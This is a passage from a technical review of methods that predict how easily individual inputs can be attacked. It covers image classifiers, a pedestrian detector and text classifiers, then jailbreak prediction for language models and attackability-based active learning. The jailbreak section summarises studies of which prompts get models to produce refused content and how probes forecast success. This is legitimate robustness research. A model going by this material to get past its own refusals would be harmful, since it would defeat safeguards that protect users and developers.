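Weng and colleagues' own results include proven errors of this kind, in which the score exceeded the L2 size of a successful attack. On the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, this happened for 15 to 25 per cent of images, depending on which wrong class the attack aimed at. On the other two ImageNet models, it happened for at most 4 per cent. Weng and colleagues say that the differences between the score and the attack size on Inception-v3 were fairly small. They were larger on a simple CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, where attacks aimed at the most likely wrong class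 needed an average perturbation of 0.262 but the average score was 0.599.

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a step that rounds each pixel value before an ordinary, fragile network processes the image. The rounded output is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the network appears extremely robust. Replacing the vertical jumps with very steep ramps makes the function Lipschitz continuous, as CLEVER requires, but random samples will still almost never land on a ramp. Rounding inside the computer can unintentionally have a similar effect, and CLEVER does not detect this.

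Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for developers who know how their model processes its input. Such a developer can ignore the rounding when computing gradients, because rounding barely changes the image. When they did this on ImageNet, with attacks aimed at random classes, the average score was 0.36 for the network without rounding and 0.26 with it, so rounding no longer made the network look safer. This handles masking that the developer knows about but not silent failures, and the score is still an estimate.

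Exact calculations on very small networks give a better idea of CLEVER's errors. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) tested CLEVER on networks with 60 hidden units that told handwritten 1s from 7s. CLEVER's Lipschitz estimates were 37 per cent too low on average, which would make the safe distance look about 59 per cent too large. Taking the largest gradient from a random sample gave an error of 42 per cent in a sixtieth of the time, so the extreme value fit improved the estimate only a little. On artificial data, CLEVER's estimates were 28 per cent too high.

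The same percentage error on every image wouldn't change the ranking, but CLEVER's errors may vary between images. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found that CLEVER's estimates were on average only 1 per cent below those of a validated method. But at one point in the training of one network, CLEVER gave a Lipschitz constant of about 127, although its estimates at every other point were below 4. The validated method showed that 127 was wrong, which couldn't be determined from CLEVER's output alone. Weng and colleagues compare average scores with average attack sizes and don't report a rank correlation across images, so it is unclear how well CLEVER ranks them.

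A certified distance requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Fast-Lip, a method from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), finds which ReLU units could switch on or off within the perturbation budget and assumes the worst case for each entry of the gradient. On networks trained to distinguish 1s from 7s, it overstated the constant by 63 per cent but took only 0.002 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for CLEVER. Overstating the constant makes the calculated distance shorter than the true one, so no perturbation smaller than the calculated distance can change the prediction. The published tests only cover networks with up to seven layers and little more than 10,000 units.

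### Adding curvature

The margin rarely falls at a constant rate, and curvature measures how that rate changes. Weng and colleagues' second paper adds curvature to CLEVER by sampling points near the input to estimate the largest curvature there. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this raised the estimated bound for 82 per cent of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24 per cent when the target was a random class.

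Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, dropped the sampling. Their score, Quad-CLEVER, uses the margin m, the gradient norm b and the curvature κ along the steepest direction, all measured at the clean input. It approximates the margin at distance r by m − br + ½κr² and solves for the distance at which this reaches zero:

$$d = \frac{2m}{b + \sqrt{b^2 - 2\kappa m}}$$

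With a margin of 1 and a gradient norm of 2, the estimate depends on the curvature as follows.

| Curvature | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| above 2 | no real solution |

At a curvature of 1.5, the quadratic is the same curve as in the DeepFool example, so the formula gives in one step the answer that DeepFool approached in three. At curvatures above 2, the number under the square root is negative, which means the approximate margin never reaches zero. At a curvature of 2.5, for instance, it never falls below 0.2.

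Xu and colleagues don't explain how they score such inputs. Using the estimate without curvature would give 0.50, which would rank the input as more attackable than one with a curvature of 1.5, even though the first input's margin falls more slowly. Calling the input unattackable would also be wrong, because the approximation covers only one direction and is reliable only close to the input.

When a solution exists, it is at most twice the first-order estimate. Xu and colleagues' scores vary by several orders of magnitude, so curvature corrections that increase the estimate can explain only a small part of that variation. Negative curvature could matter more because it can shrink the estimate by any factor.

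### Predicting the effort of testing a pedestrian detector

Xu and colleagues applied the score to YOLOv8s, a network that finds people in street scenes. Their margin is the logarithm of the network's confidence in a detection minus the logarithm of the detection threshold, so it reaches zero when the network would miss the person. An image's score is the lowest score of any person detected in it, because an attack counted as successful in the tests if it made the network miss one person.

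Part of the curvature may come from this choice of margin. Suppose the confidence is a sigmoid of a logit that falls by 1 per unit of distance. With a confidence of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.25, the true distance is 4.0. The first-order estimate is 26.7 because a sigmoid is nearly flat at high confidence, and adding a curvature term reduces the estimate to 6.5. A margin measured in logits would have given 4.0 without that term.

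The experiments used driving scenes from BDD100K and a harder set of images, EventPed, which includes night scenes and partly hidden pedestrians. Xu and colleagues ran PGD and a second attack for up to 500 iterations and recorded when each first succeeded. They also used the score to assign more iterations to images with scores indicating greater difficulty. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the score and the iterations needed, then the percentage-point change in success rate relative to two other ways of assigning about the same average number of iterations.

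| Images | Attack | Correlation | Versus random assignment | Versus equal assignment | Iterations saved per image at equal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | PGD | 0.975 | +5.78 | +3.45 | 11.42 |
| BDD100K | second | 0.607 | +5.00 | +2.52 | 2.36 |
| EventPed | PGD | 0.922 | +1.69 | −0.41 | 2.25 |
| EventPed | second | 0.701 | +0.07 | +2.67 | 2.13 |

The correlations for PGD are high for a score that requires no attack, but they measure how well the score predicts effort, not the minimum perturbation. Effort and minimum perturbation are probably closely related for PGD, which moves by a small, fixed amount at each iteration and so needs more iterations to reach a more distant boundary. For the second attack, effort depends on more than distance. On BDD100K, the correlation between the score and this attack's effort fell from 0.74 for images with one person to 0.50 for images with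 three, perhaps because the score considers only the most vulnerable person.

On EventPed, the hardest fifth of the images under PGD also overlapped by 80 per cent with the hardest fifth under the second attack. The score's hardest fifth overlapped less with each attack's, by 73 per cent for PGD and 65 per cent for the second attack. The score therefore misses some of the difficulty that the two attacks have in common.

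The gains from assigning iterations by predicted difficulty are less convincing. The 5.78-point gain is over random assignment, which nobody would use in practice. Compared with giving every image the same number of iterations, the largest gain is 3.45 points, and PGD on EventPed did slightly worse. The table also implies that random assignment was 2 to 2.5 points worse than equal assignment in three of the four cases but 2.6 points better in the other. This reversal has no obvious explanation, and Xu and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of two or three points may be partly noise. The method also saves fewer iterations if testers stop each attack as soon as it succeeds, because an easy image then uses few iterations however many it is allowed.

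Xu and colleagues tested only one detector architecture, retrained for each collection, and didn't compare their score with the first-order estimate, CLEVER or the network's own confidence. Their results are good evidence that the clean input contains information about how much effort an attack will need, but they don't show that curvature is necessary to extract it.

### An exact distance, but not in pixels

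Part of the calculation can be exact for a concept bottleneck model, which first converts an image into scores for concepts that people understand, such as "curved beak", and then computes the class from these scores. If this last stage is linear, the earlier formula for the distance from an encoding to a boundary also gives the exact distance from the concept scores to each boundary. The attackability score in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* is the reciprocal of the smallest such distance, and computing it takes one forward pass and no gradients.

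But an attacker usually changes pixels, and the exact result doesn't apply to pixel distances. If the concept scores can change by at most L per unit of change in the image, the pixel distance is at least the concept distance divided by L. The paper's theorem that a larger concept change always requires a larger pixel change doesn't follow from this bound. Suppose changing pixels can move the concept scores at a rate of 10 in one direction but only 1 in another. A concept change of 1 in the first direction then needs a pixel change of 0.1, while a smaller concept change of 0.5 in the second needs a pixel change of 0.5.

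The reported distances are also doubtful. In the experiment, which used 312 concepts and 15 bird species, a training method designed to increase the concept distance raised its average from 0.46 to about 4,250. But every concept score lies between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If a bird were 4,250 from the nearest boundary, the model would assign every possible image to the same species. It was right on 61.6 per cent of images, so the reported number can't be the distance to the nearest boundary. The abstract reports a 2.2 per cent loss of accuracy, but the model with this distance was 10.6 points less accurate than the original.

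### Access and computation

The table compares these methods with the attackability detector that Raina and Gales trained.

| Method | Access to the target model | Preparation | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | none | attacks on 10,000 images for each seen model | one forward pass through each of three seen models |
| First-order estimate | gradients | none | one gradient per rival class |
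| DeepFool | gradients | none | the same, usually repeated fewer than three times |
| CLEVER | gradients | none | up to 512,000 gradients per rival class |
| Quad-CLEVER | gradients and curvature | none | one gradient and one curvature calculation per detected person |
| Concept distance | concept scores and final weights | none | one forward pass |

Quad-CLEVER needs the curvature in only one direction, so it avoids computing the full table of second derivatives, which would have over nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Finding that curvature typically takes about as much computation as a few gradients. This is far less than 500 iterations of an attack, but not much less than DeepFool, which also returns a perturbation that demonstrably works. A few steps of DeepFool are therefore the natural baseline for any such score when the gradients are available. The trained detector is more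 useful to someone who can't get the target's gradients but can attack similar models in advance.

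## Do the predictions still hold when the attack changes?

A detector trained on the results of one attack learns which samples are easy to attack that way, but a real attacker may use a different attack. Raina and Gales trained their image detector on the results of FGSM, a fast but weak attack. The detector's predictions are useful against other attacks only if those attacks also succeed most easily on the same images.

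### Attacks on images mostly agree

Raina and Gales ranked images by their minimum perturbation under FGSM and five other attacks. BIM takes repeated FGSM steps without PGD's random start. L-BFGS and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack both treat the search for a small perturbation as an optimisation problem. JSMA uses gradients to choose a few pixels to change. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the FGSM ranking and four of the other rankings for each seen model.

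| Dataset | Model | PGD | BIM | CW | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 0.840 | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 0.849 | 0.866 | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt | 0.900 | 0.914 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 0.911 | 0.921 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

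The correlations for JSMA were similar. Agreement was weakest for the two most accurate classifiers, VGG and ResNeXt on CIFAR-10. A less accurate classifier probably has more images close to its decision boundary, where FGSM's single straight step is a better approximation.

High correlations are not very surprising, because all six attacks follow the gradients of the same model. On a linear classifier, even distances measured in different norms rank the images identically. An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a harder test.

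Even with a correlation of 0.85, the extreme cases can also differ between attacks. If the perturbation sizes followed a bell curve under both attacks, about 83 per cent of the more attackable half under one attack would also be in that half under the other, but only about half of the most robust 1 per cent would be the same images. Predictions about attackable images, which are common, should therefore hold better when the attack changes than predictions about very robust ones.

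### The image detector against PGD

In the unmatched evaluation, Raina and Gales kept the detector they had trained with FGSM but labelled the test images with eight-step PGD. PGD finds smaller perturbations, so the old thresholds would have counted more images as attackable and fewer as robust. They therefore lowered the attackable threshold by 40 per cent, to 0.03, and the robust threshold by 74 per cent, to 0.10. The larger drop in the robust threshold suggests that FGSM overstates the perturbation needed most for images that are hard to attack.

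The table gives the F1 scores. As before, "all" concerns the target alone, and "uni" the target and all three seen models.

| Images sought | Setting | Dataset | Target's confidence | Seen models' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable | all | CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.776 | 0.797 |
| Attackable | all | CIFAR-100 | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| Attackable | uni | CIFAR-10 | 0.636 | 0.754 | 0.777 |
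| Attackable | uni | CIFAR-100 | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.893 |
| Robust | all | CIFAR-10 | 0.195 | 0.291 | 0.146 |
| Robust | all | CIFAR-100 | 0.088 | 0.114 | 0.307 |
| Robust | uni | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| Robust | uni | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.233 |

For attackable images, the detector beat the seen models' confidence by 0.021 to 0.025 in all four comparisons. These leads are small but too large for the choice of test images to explain. They are also more consistent than in the matched evaluation, where two of the four were below 0.005. For universally attackable images, the detector's scores were higher than the matched ones (0.682 and 0.831), but the new thresholds also changed the share of attackable images, so the higher scores don't mean it predicts PGD better than FGSM.

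On CIFAR-10, the seen models' confidence predicted the target's weaknesses much better than the target's own confidence did. Averaging over three models probably cancels some of their individual quirks. The detector also averages over three models, so much of its advantage over the target's confidence may come from averaging rather than from its training.

The results for robust images are much weaker. By the same reasoning as in the matched evaluation, the lowest scores imply that at most about 40 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were universally robust, and at most about 25 on CIFAR-100. With 40 such images, a detector that flagged two images, one of them correctly, would score 0.048, so the detector's lead on CIFAR-10 could depend on a single image.

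The CIFAR-100 score of 0.233 is better evidence. With 25 universally robust images, a detector could get this score by flagging 18 images and being right about 5. Random flagging would almost never do so well, though most of the flagged images would still not be universally robust. The detector was again the worst of the three methods on CIFAR-10 and the best on CIFAR-100 when the task was to find images that are robust on the target alone.

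### How large is a change to a sentence?

Text has no obvious counterpart to the size of a pixel change. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while replacing several words with synonyms may barely change the meaning. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales therefore separate two kinds of constraint on an attacker.

Some constraints determine which rewrites an attack may try. An attack might have to leave common words such as "the" alone, replace nouns only with nouns, or take its replacements from a particular source of synonyms. Together these rules define a set A of permitted rewrites. A distance constraint then limits how far a permitted rewrite may move from the original meaning. The minimum perturbation is the shortest distance at which a permitted rewrite changes the prediction:

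$$\hat{\delta}_n^{(k)} = \min_{\tilde{x} \in A,\; F_k(\tilde{x}) \neq F_k(x_n)} G(x_n, \tilde{x})$$

A common choice for the distance G uses a network such as the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector. If h and h̃ are the vectors of the original and the rewrite, both scaled to length 1, then

$$G(x, \tilde{x}) = 1 - h^{T}\tilde{h}$$

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as the angle between them increases. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a distance of 0.2.

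Suppose an attack can try three rewrites of a film review, at distances of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30 from the original, and only the last two change the model's prediction. The minimum perturbation is 0.12. Another attack with a different list of synonyms may be unable to produce the rewrite at 0.12, which raises the minimum to 0.30. The review's attackability therefore depends on the attacker's rules, even when the model, review and distance measure stay the same. This can't happen in the same way with images, because every image attack can in principle make any pixel change within its budget.

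An attack also tries only a small fraction of the changes its rules permit. If each of ten words has ten permitted replacements, the sentence has 11¹⁰ versions, or about 26 billion. The smallest successful change the attack finds is therefore again an upper bound, this time on the smallest that would succeed under its own rules.

### The text detector when the attack stays the same

The experiments used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), labelled positive or negative, and tweets labelled with one of six emotions. The four classifiers, BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and Electra, are transformers with about 110 million parameters each. Raina and Gales used the first three as seen models and Electra as the target. The detectors had the same design as those for images but much less training data (872 reviews and 2,000 tweets).

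The labels came from an attack called TextFooler, which limits how far a rewrite can be from the original, both as a whole sentence and word by word. Samples counted as attackable if their minimum perturbation was below 0.15 and as robust if it was above 0.35. The table gives the F1 scores in the matched evaluation.

| Samples sought | Setting | Dataset | Target's confidence | Seen models' confidence | Detector |
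|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable | all | SST | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.461 |
| Attackable | all | Twitter | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| Attackable | uni | SST | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.281 |
| Attackable | uni | Twitter | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.435 |
| Robust | all | SST | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.476 |
| Robust | all | Twitter | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.220 |
| Robust | uni | SST | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.302 |
| Robust | uni | Twitter | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.091 |

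The detector's leads in finding attackable samples are much larger than they were for images. Fewer than 100 of the 1,820 reviews in the test set (at most about 5 per cent) were universally attackable, so the score of 0.281 is imprecise. But the detector's lead of 0.171 is too large to be due to the choice of reviews.

In Raina and Gales's own results, the detector scored below both confidence baselines in two cases, although they claim it was the best at finding attackable samples in every setting. For reviews attackable on Electra but not on all the seen models, it scored 0.130 and both baselines scored 0.165. For tweets attackable on Electra alone, it scored 0.055 and the baselines scored 0.062 and 0.063.

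The target's confidence seems to be almost useless for predicting which tweets are attackable. If it did no better than flagging every tweet, its scores would imply that 17.6 per cent of tweets were universally attackable, 12.4 per cent were attackable on Electra but not on all the seen models, and 29.6 per cent were attackable on Electra in total. The first two figures should add up to the third, and they nearly do, at 30.0 per cent. That would be an odd coincidence if confidence were much better than flagging everything, though it isn't proof.

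### What happened under a second attack

For the unmatched evaluation, Raina and Gales relabelled the test samples with the BAE attack, which replaces words with a language model's suggestions. BAE restricts only the distance between sentences, so it finds smaller perturbations than TextFooler. To compensate, they lowered the attackable threshold from 0.15 to 0.03 and left the robust threshold at 0.35.

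The three methods had almost identical scores for universally attackable samples: 0.555 on SST, and 0.582 or 0.583 on Twitter. These scores are evidence of failure, even though they are much higher than the detector's matched scores of 0.281 and 0.435, because a method that flags every sample scores 0.555 when 38 per cent of samples are attackable and 0.582 when 41 per cent are. The methods probably tied because none had a cut-off that did noticeably better than flagging everything. Raina and Gales conclude only that the detector did no better than confidence, but the ties suggest that confidence failed too.

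The lower threshold also didn't make the two tests comparable. Under TextFooler, at most about 5 per cent of reviews and 18 per cent of tweets were universally attackable. So many samples are attackable under BAE that a weak signal barely changes F1. If the detector's outputs followed bell curves of equal width for attackable and other samples, a detector with an AUROC of 0.55 would still have an F1 of about 0.555 on SST, and one with an AUROC of 0.60 would reach only 0.56. The results therefore rule out a strong signal but not a weak one. A stricter threshold, or reporting the AUROC, would have made the test more informative.

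The rankings are clearer evidence. The Spearman correlations between the minimum perturbations under TextFooler and BAE were as follows.

| Classifier | SST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.059 | 0.069 |
| XLNet | 0.165 | 0.087 |
| RoBERTa | 0.123 | 0.026 |

Even at a correlation of 0.165, the more attackable half of the inputs under one attack would contain only about 56 per cent of the more attackable half under the other. Chance alone would give 50 per cent, and the correlation of 0.85 typical of the CIFAR-10 images would give 83 per cent. With 2,000 tweets, a correlation of 0.026 is indistinguishable from zero.

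Predictions of which reviews were robust carried over somewhat better. On SST, the detector scored 0.250 for universally robust reviews under BAE, compared with 0.129 for the seen models' confidence. Raina and Gales suggest that the same samples may be robust to different attacks. This can't be confirmed on Twitter, because the seen models' confidence scored 0.001 there, which implies that only one of the 2,000 tweets was universally robust.

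### Do different rules explain the disagreement?

Raina and Gales attribute this to differences in which rewrites each attack permits. A review can have a close adversarial example under one attack's constraints and none nearby under another's. They support this explanation with the fooling rates of four attacks on SST (the share of correctly classified reviews on which each attack succeeds). They added two attacks, a genetic algorithm and PWWS, which takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, and ran all four with their default limits.

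Individual attacks fooled the classifiers on 61 to 85 per cent of reviews, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96 to 98 per cent. How much this supports the paper's explanation depends on how that combined rate compares with two extreme cases. If the same reviews were easy for every attack, combining the attacks would add nothing to the best single attack's rate. If their successes were unrelated, the combined rate would be the figure in the last column.

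| Classifier | Best single attack | All four combined | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.7% | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| XLNet | 79.1% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| RoBERTa | 85.4% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Electra | 76.1% | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The combined rates are much closer to the figures for unrelated attacks, which fits the low rank correlations. But on BERT, about 65 reviews (3.9 per cent of those correctly classified) withstood all four attacks, whereas only about 5 would have done so if the attacks were unrelated. The other classifiers had three to seven times as many as expected. So some reviews seem to be hard for every attack, which may be why the detector still found some of the robust ones under BAE.

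The fooling rates show that the attacks succeed on different reviews, but not why. The four attacks differ in their search methods, distance limits and permitted rewrites. TextFooler and BAE also measure distance differently, which alone could lower the correlation between their rankings. A better test would compare two attacks that differ only in their permitted rewrites.

BAE's results may also be too noisy to predict. Training a detector on BAE's results and testing it on BAE would help settle this. If that detector worked, the problem would be disagreement between attacks. If it failed too, the clean text may contain little information about BAE's minimum perturbations, or BAE may measure them badly.

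One remedy would be to run several attacks on each sample and keep the smallest distance, as Scionis and colleagues do for images. All the distances would have to use the same measure. The label would still depend on which attacks were used, but a detector trained on it would at least not learn the peculiarities of a single attack.

### Predicting which prompts a language model is vulnerable to

The text classifiers above are small by current standards and only choose between fixed labels, whereas generative language models write answers. Attackers often want these models to write something their developers trained them to refuse, and a prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Several recent studies predict such failures for individual prompts, but few make the prediction from the unaltered prompt, and it's rarely clear how well the predictions hold for new attacks.

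In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed test of new attacks. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. An automatic grader decided which attempts had succeeded. For each model, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict success from the model's internal state at the last word or word fragment of the prompt. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

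When the test attempts came from the same 35 methods as the training attempts, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on three of the models and at least 70 per cent on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. The probes often did worse than guessing on the omitted method, and their average accuracy was typically below 70 per cent. Only the probes for the Mistral model did consistently better. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of prompts.

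Part of this pattern could simply reflect large differences in how often the methods worked. On Mistral, for example, the median success rate was 26 per cent, but the best method exceeded 90 per cent. A probe could therefore do well by identifying the method and using its average success rate. If half of the attempts used a method that succeeded 90 per cent of the time and half used one that succeeded 10 per cent of the time, this strategy would be right 90 per cent of the time without distinguishing one request from another. It would fail on an unfamiliar method. Comparing the probes with predictions based only on each method's average success rate would show how much the probes had learned about individual requests.

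These probes also score the prompt after the attacker has altered it, so they don't measure attackability as defined for images. Like the transfer ranking by Levy and colleagues, they evaluate finished attacks. *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* (2025) similarly uses a small network to estimate, from a model's internal states, how likely an input is to jailbreak that model.

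*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a score that can also be applied to a plain harmful request. It estimates how much probability the model gives to harmful continuations, even when its most likely answer is a refusal. Like the logit margin, the score measures how close the model came to answering differently. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 2 per cent of the time, a single test will probably record a refusal, but there is an 87 per cent chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries. The study reports that the score predicts how often harmful answers appear when the model answers each prompt 100 times. Because the prompt stays fixed, this result doesn't show whether the score predicts what happens when an attacker changes the prompt.

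It is also uncertain whether predictions for one language model apply to another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained in the same way can have different weaknesses. Similarly, Katzir and Elovici found that attacks made using one image classifier could work when attacks made using another, which differed only in its starting weights, did not.

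Evidence from work on predicting the vulnerability of whole models points the other way. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to identify the most susceptible quarter of 79 language models from their answers to 50 of 2,622 prompts. Their method compares a new model's answers with those of models already tested, and combines this with the new model's failure rate on the 50 prompts. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing.

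One of their baselines is more relevant to individual prompts. The Rasch model, borrowed from educational testing, gives each prompt a single difficulty and each language model a single level of resistance, and predicts the outcome from the difference. It therefore assumes that the same prompts are the most dangerous for every model. With ten or more prompts, it predicted the models' overall failure rates better than the comparison of answers did on its own. This suggests that the assumption is at least partly right, but the result is weak evidence about any one prompt because errors on individual prompts can cancel out in an overall rate.

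### Ordinary rewording and misleading text

Models can also fail when someone rewords a question without meaning any harm. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) had language models write nine rewordings of each of 11,469 questions from the TriviaQA and HotpotQA collections. They then tested how well several methods could predict whether a LLaMA or Mistral model would answer each version correctly.

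The best accuracy was about 66 per cent on TriviaQA and 71 per cent on HotpotQA. Always predicting failure would have been right about 89 per cent of the time on HotpotQA, because the published precision and recall imply that the models answered only about 11 per cent of its prompts correctly. The best predictor was still somewhat informative, with an F1 of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for labelling every prompt as answerable. Asking the models to predict their own success helped little, because LLaMA predicted that it would succeed on nearly every prompt.

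Even a predictor that does well on this test might be a poor measure of sensitivity to wording. If the model gets a question wrong in all ten versions, the result is easy to predict, but the wording makes no difference. How often the answer changes between versions of the same question would be a closer measure of attackability. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using a Taylor expansion like the one behind the first-order distance estimate for images. It derives an upper bound on how much a change of wording can alter the log probability of the model's next word, and reports that the bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of sensitivity.

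*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports the test closest to the image experiments. The models answer questions about images and were further trained with reinforcement learning. The test measures a model's certainty on the unaltered prompt, then adds misleading text and checks which answers stay correct. For SpaceR, certainty separated the answers that stayed correct from those that didn't with an AUROC above 0.94. For Vision-R1, under one kind of added text, the AUROC was only 0.565, barely better than guessing.

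Whether certainty is a good guide depends on the model, as it does for the logit margin in image classifiers. SpaceR scored high, but its answers were less faithful to its written reasoning. It may have kept its answers under misleading text partly because it made little use of the text.

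## Does labelling the inputs closest to the decision boundary improve active learning?

Even an imperfect prediction of attackability could help in choosing training data, because a developer who picks a few hundred samples doesn't need to be right about every one. Active learning is a natural place to try this. It aims to train models with few labels, which is useful when only a specialist can label the data, as with medical scans.

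The developer starts with a small labelled set and a large collection of unlabelled samples, called the pool. After training a model on the labelled set, the developer scores the samples in the pool with a rule called the acquisition function. People label the samples with the highest scores, the developer retrains the model, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget (the maximum number of labels) runs out. The usual baseline is to pick samples at random.

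### Why the boundary might be the place to look

Suppose 1,000 points are evenly spaced along a line, with class A to the left of an unknown threshold and class B to the right. The model puts its boundary midway between the closest labelled points of the two classes. Labelling the point nearest the boundary each time halves the stretch where the class is uncertain, so about 10 labels determine the class of every point. Ten random labels would leave about 170 points uncertain on average. *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (Ducoffe and Precioso, 2018) cites a 2007 proof by Balcan and colleagues that labelling near the boundary can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed in specific cases.

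The example assumes that the labels are correct and that there is only one boundary. If someone mislabels the first point, every later query may fall in the wrong half of the line. If a second stretch of class B lay far to the left, queries near the known boundary would not find it. *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (Jung, Salehi and Schmeink, 2026) describes the same trade-off in real networks. Uncertainty-based acquisition functions refine boundaries the network has already found, while those that select representative samples explore the data but don't concentrate on the boundary.

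### DeepFool Active Learning

Ducoffe and Precioso's method, DeepFool Active Learning (DFAL), uses the minimum perturbation as its acquisition function. Each round begins by training the network on the current labelled set. DFAL then draws a random subset of the pool and uses DeepFool to push each image in it across the nearest boundary. A person labels the images with the smallest perturbations, measured by L2 norm. DFAL adds each of these images to the training set along with its perturbed copy, under the same label. Ducoffe and Precioso argue that the copies can't introduce wrong labels, since such a small change should not alter what the image shows.

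They tested the method on MNIST, on photographs of shoes and handbags (Shoe-Bag), and on sketches of cats, faces, angels and dolphins (Quick-Draw), using LeNet5 and VGG8, which were small networks even then. One baseline picked the images whose predicted probabilities had the highest entropy, or were spread most evenly over the classes. Another, core-set selection, picked images so that every image in the pool had a labelled image with a similar encoding. The table gives percentage accuracy after 100 and 1,000 labels, averaged over five trials.

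| Dataset | Network | DFAL | Core-set | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet5 | 82.8 / 98.0 | 78.9 / 98.0 | 58.0 / 96.4 | 77.6 / 95.3 |
| MNIST | VGG8 | 84.3 / 98.6 | 78.8 / 97.9 | 45.6 / 94.6 | 69.8 / 94.5 |
| Shoe-Bag | LeNet5 | 94.6 / 99.1 | 92.5 / 99.3 | 95.8 / 99.0 | 95.5 / 98.1 |
| Shoe-Bag | VGG8 | 87.7 / 99.5 | 50.0 / 99.1 | 83.8 / 83.8 | 86.8 / 97.1 |
| Quick-Draw | LeNet5 | 82.6 / 91.1 | 79.6 / 90.5 | 69.2 / 89.1 | 78.1 / 89.4 |
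| Quick-Draw | VGG8 | 84.2 / 93.9 | 66.7 / 92.6 | 52.8 / 91.0 | 78.3 / 89.9 |

(The original prints the core-set figure of 50.0 as 0.50, presumably a proportion.)

With 1,000 labels, DFAL beat random selection by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. It ranged from 0.2 points behind core-set selection to 1.3 points ahead. Ducoffe and Precioso claim that DFAL always beat random selection, but with 100 labels on Shoe-Bag, LeNet5 did slightly better when the images were chosen at random.

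These results don't show how much of the gain came from choosing images near the boundary. DFAL trained on twice as many images as most of the baselines, because only DFAL added perturbed copies. Ducoffe and Precioso don't report results for random selection with perturbed copies, which would have been a fairer comparison.

Entropy did worse than random selection in five of the six cases at 100 labels, possibly because the top-scoring images resembled each other. DFAL may have been less likely to pick near-duplicates because it ranked a random subset of the pool, whereas the entropy baseline ranked all of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because BALD, which favours images on which randomly thinned versions of the network disagree, also ranked a random subset and usually did worse than random selection at 100 labels.

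Some of the published numbers also look odd. On Shoe-Bag with VGG8, the entropy baseline's accuracy is exactly 83.75 per cent at 100, 500, 800 and 1,000 labels. Averages over five trials would hardly ever match like this, so the table may repeat an earlier value, and it is unclear what some baselines scored at 1,000 labels.

DFAL was also faster than core-set selection, taking 127 seconds to choose 10 images from a pool of 800, compared with 785 to 892 seconds. But the core-set baseline used a slow optimisation routine, and later researchers often use a greedy version instead. DFAL took about 0.16 seconds per image, so scanning all 60,000 MNIST training images would take 2.6 hours per round. The entropy baseline needs only one forward pass per image.

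An experiment by Ducoffe and Precioso bears on whether the same samples are useful to different models. They used one network to choose 1,000 images and trained the other network on them. DFAL's choices beat random ones in five of six cases, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Core-set choices also beat random ones in five cases, though by less in each, so images don't have to be close to the boundary to be useful to another network.

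### Does distance do better than the model's own probabilities?

*Robust Active Learning* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested DFAL without the perturbed copies, so its experiments are a better test of the selection rule itself. It compared 11 acquisition functions, including random selection, on six combinations of dataset and network. With ordinary training, DFAL, which chooses images close to the boundary, ended 0.6 to 3.1 points above random selection.

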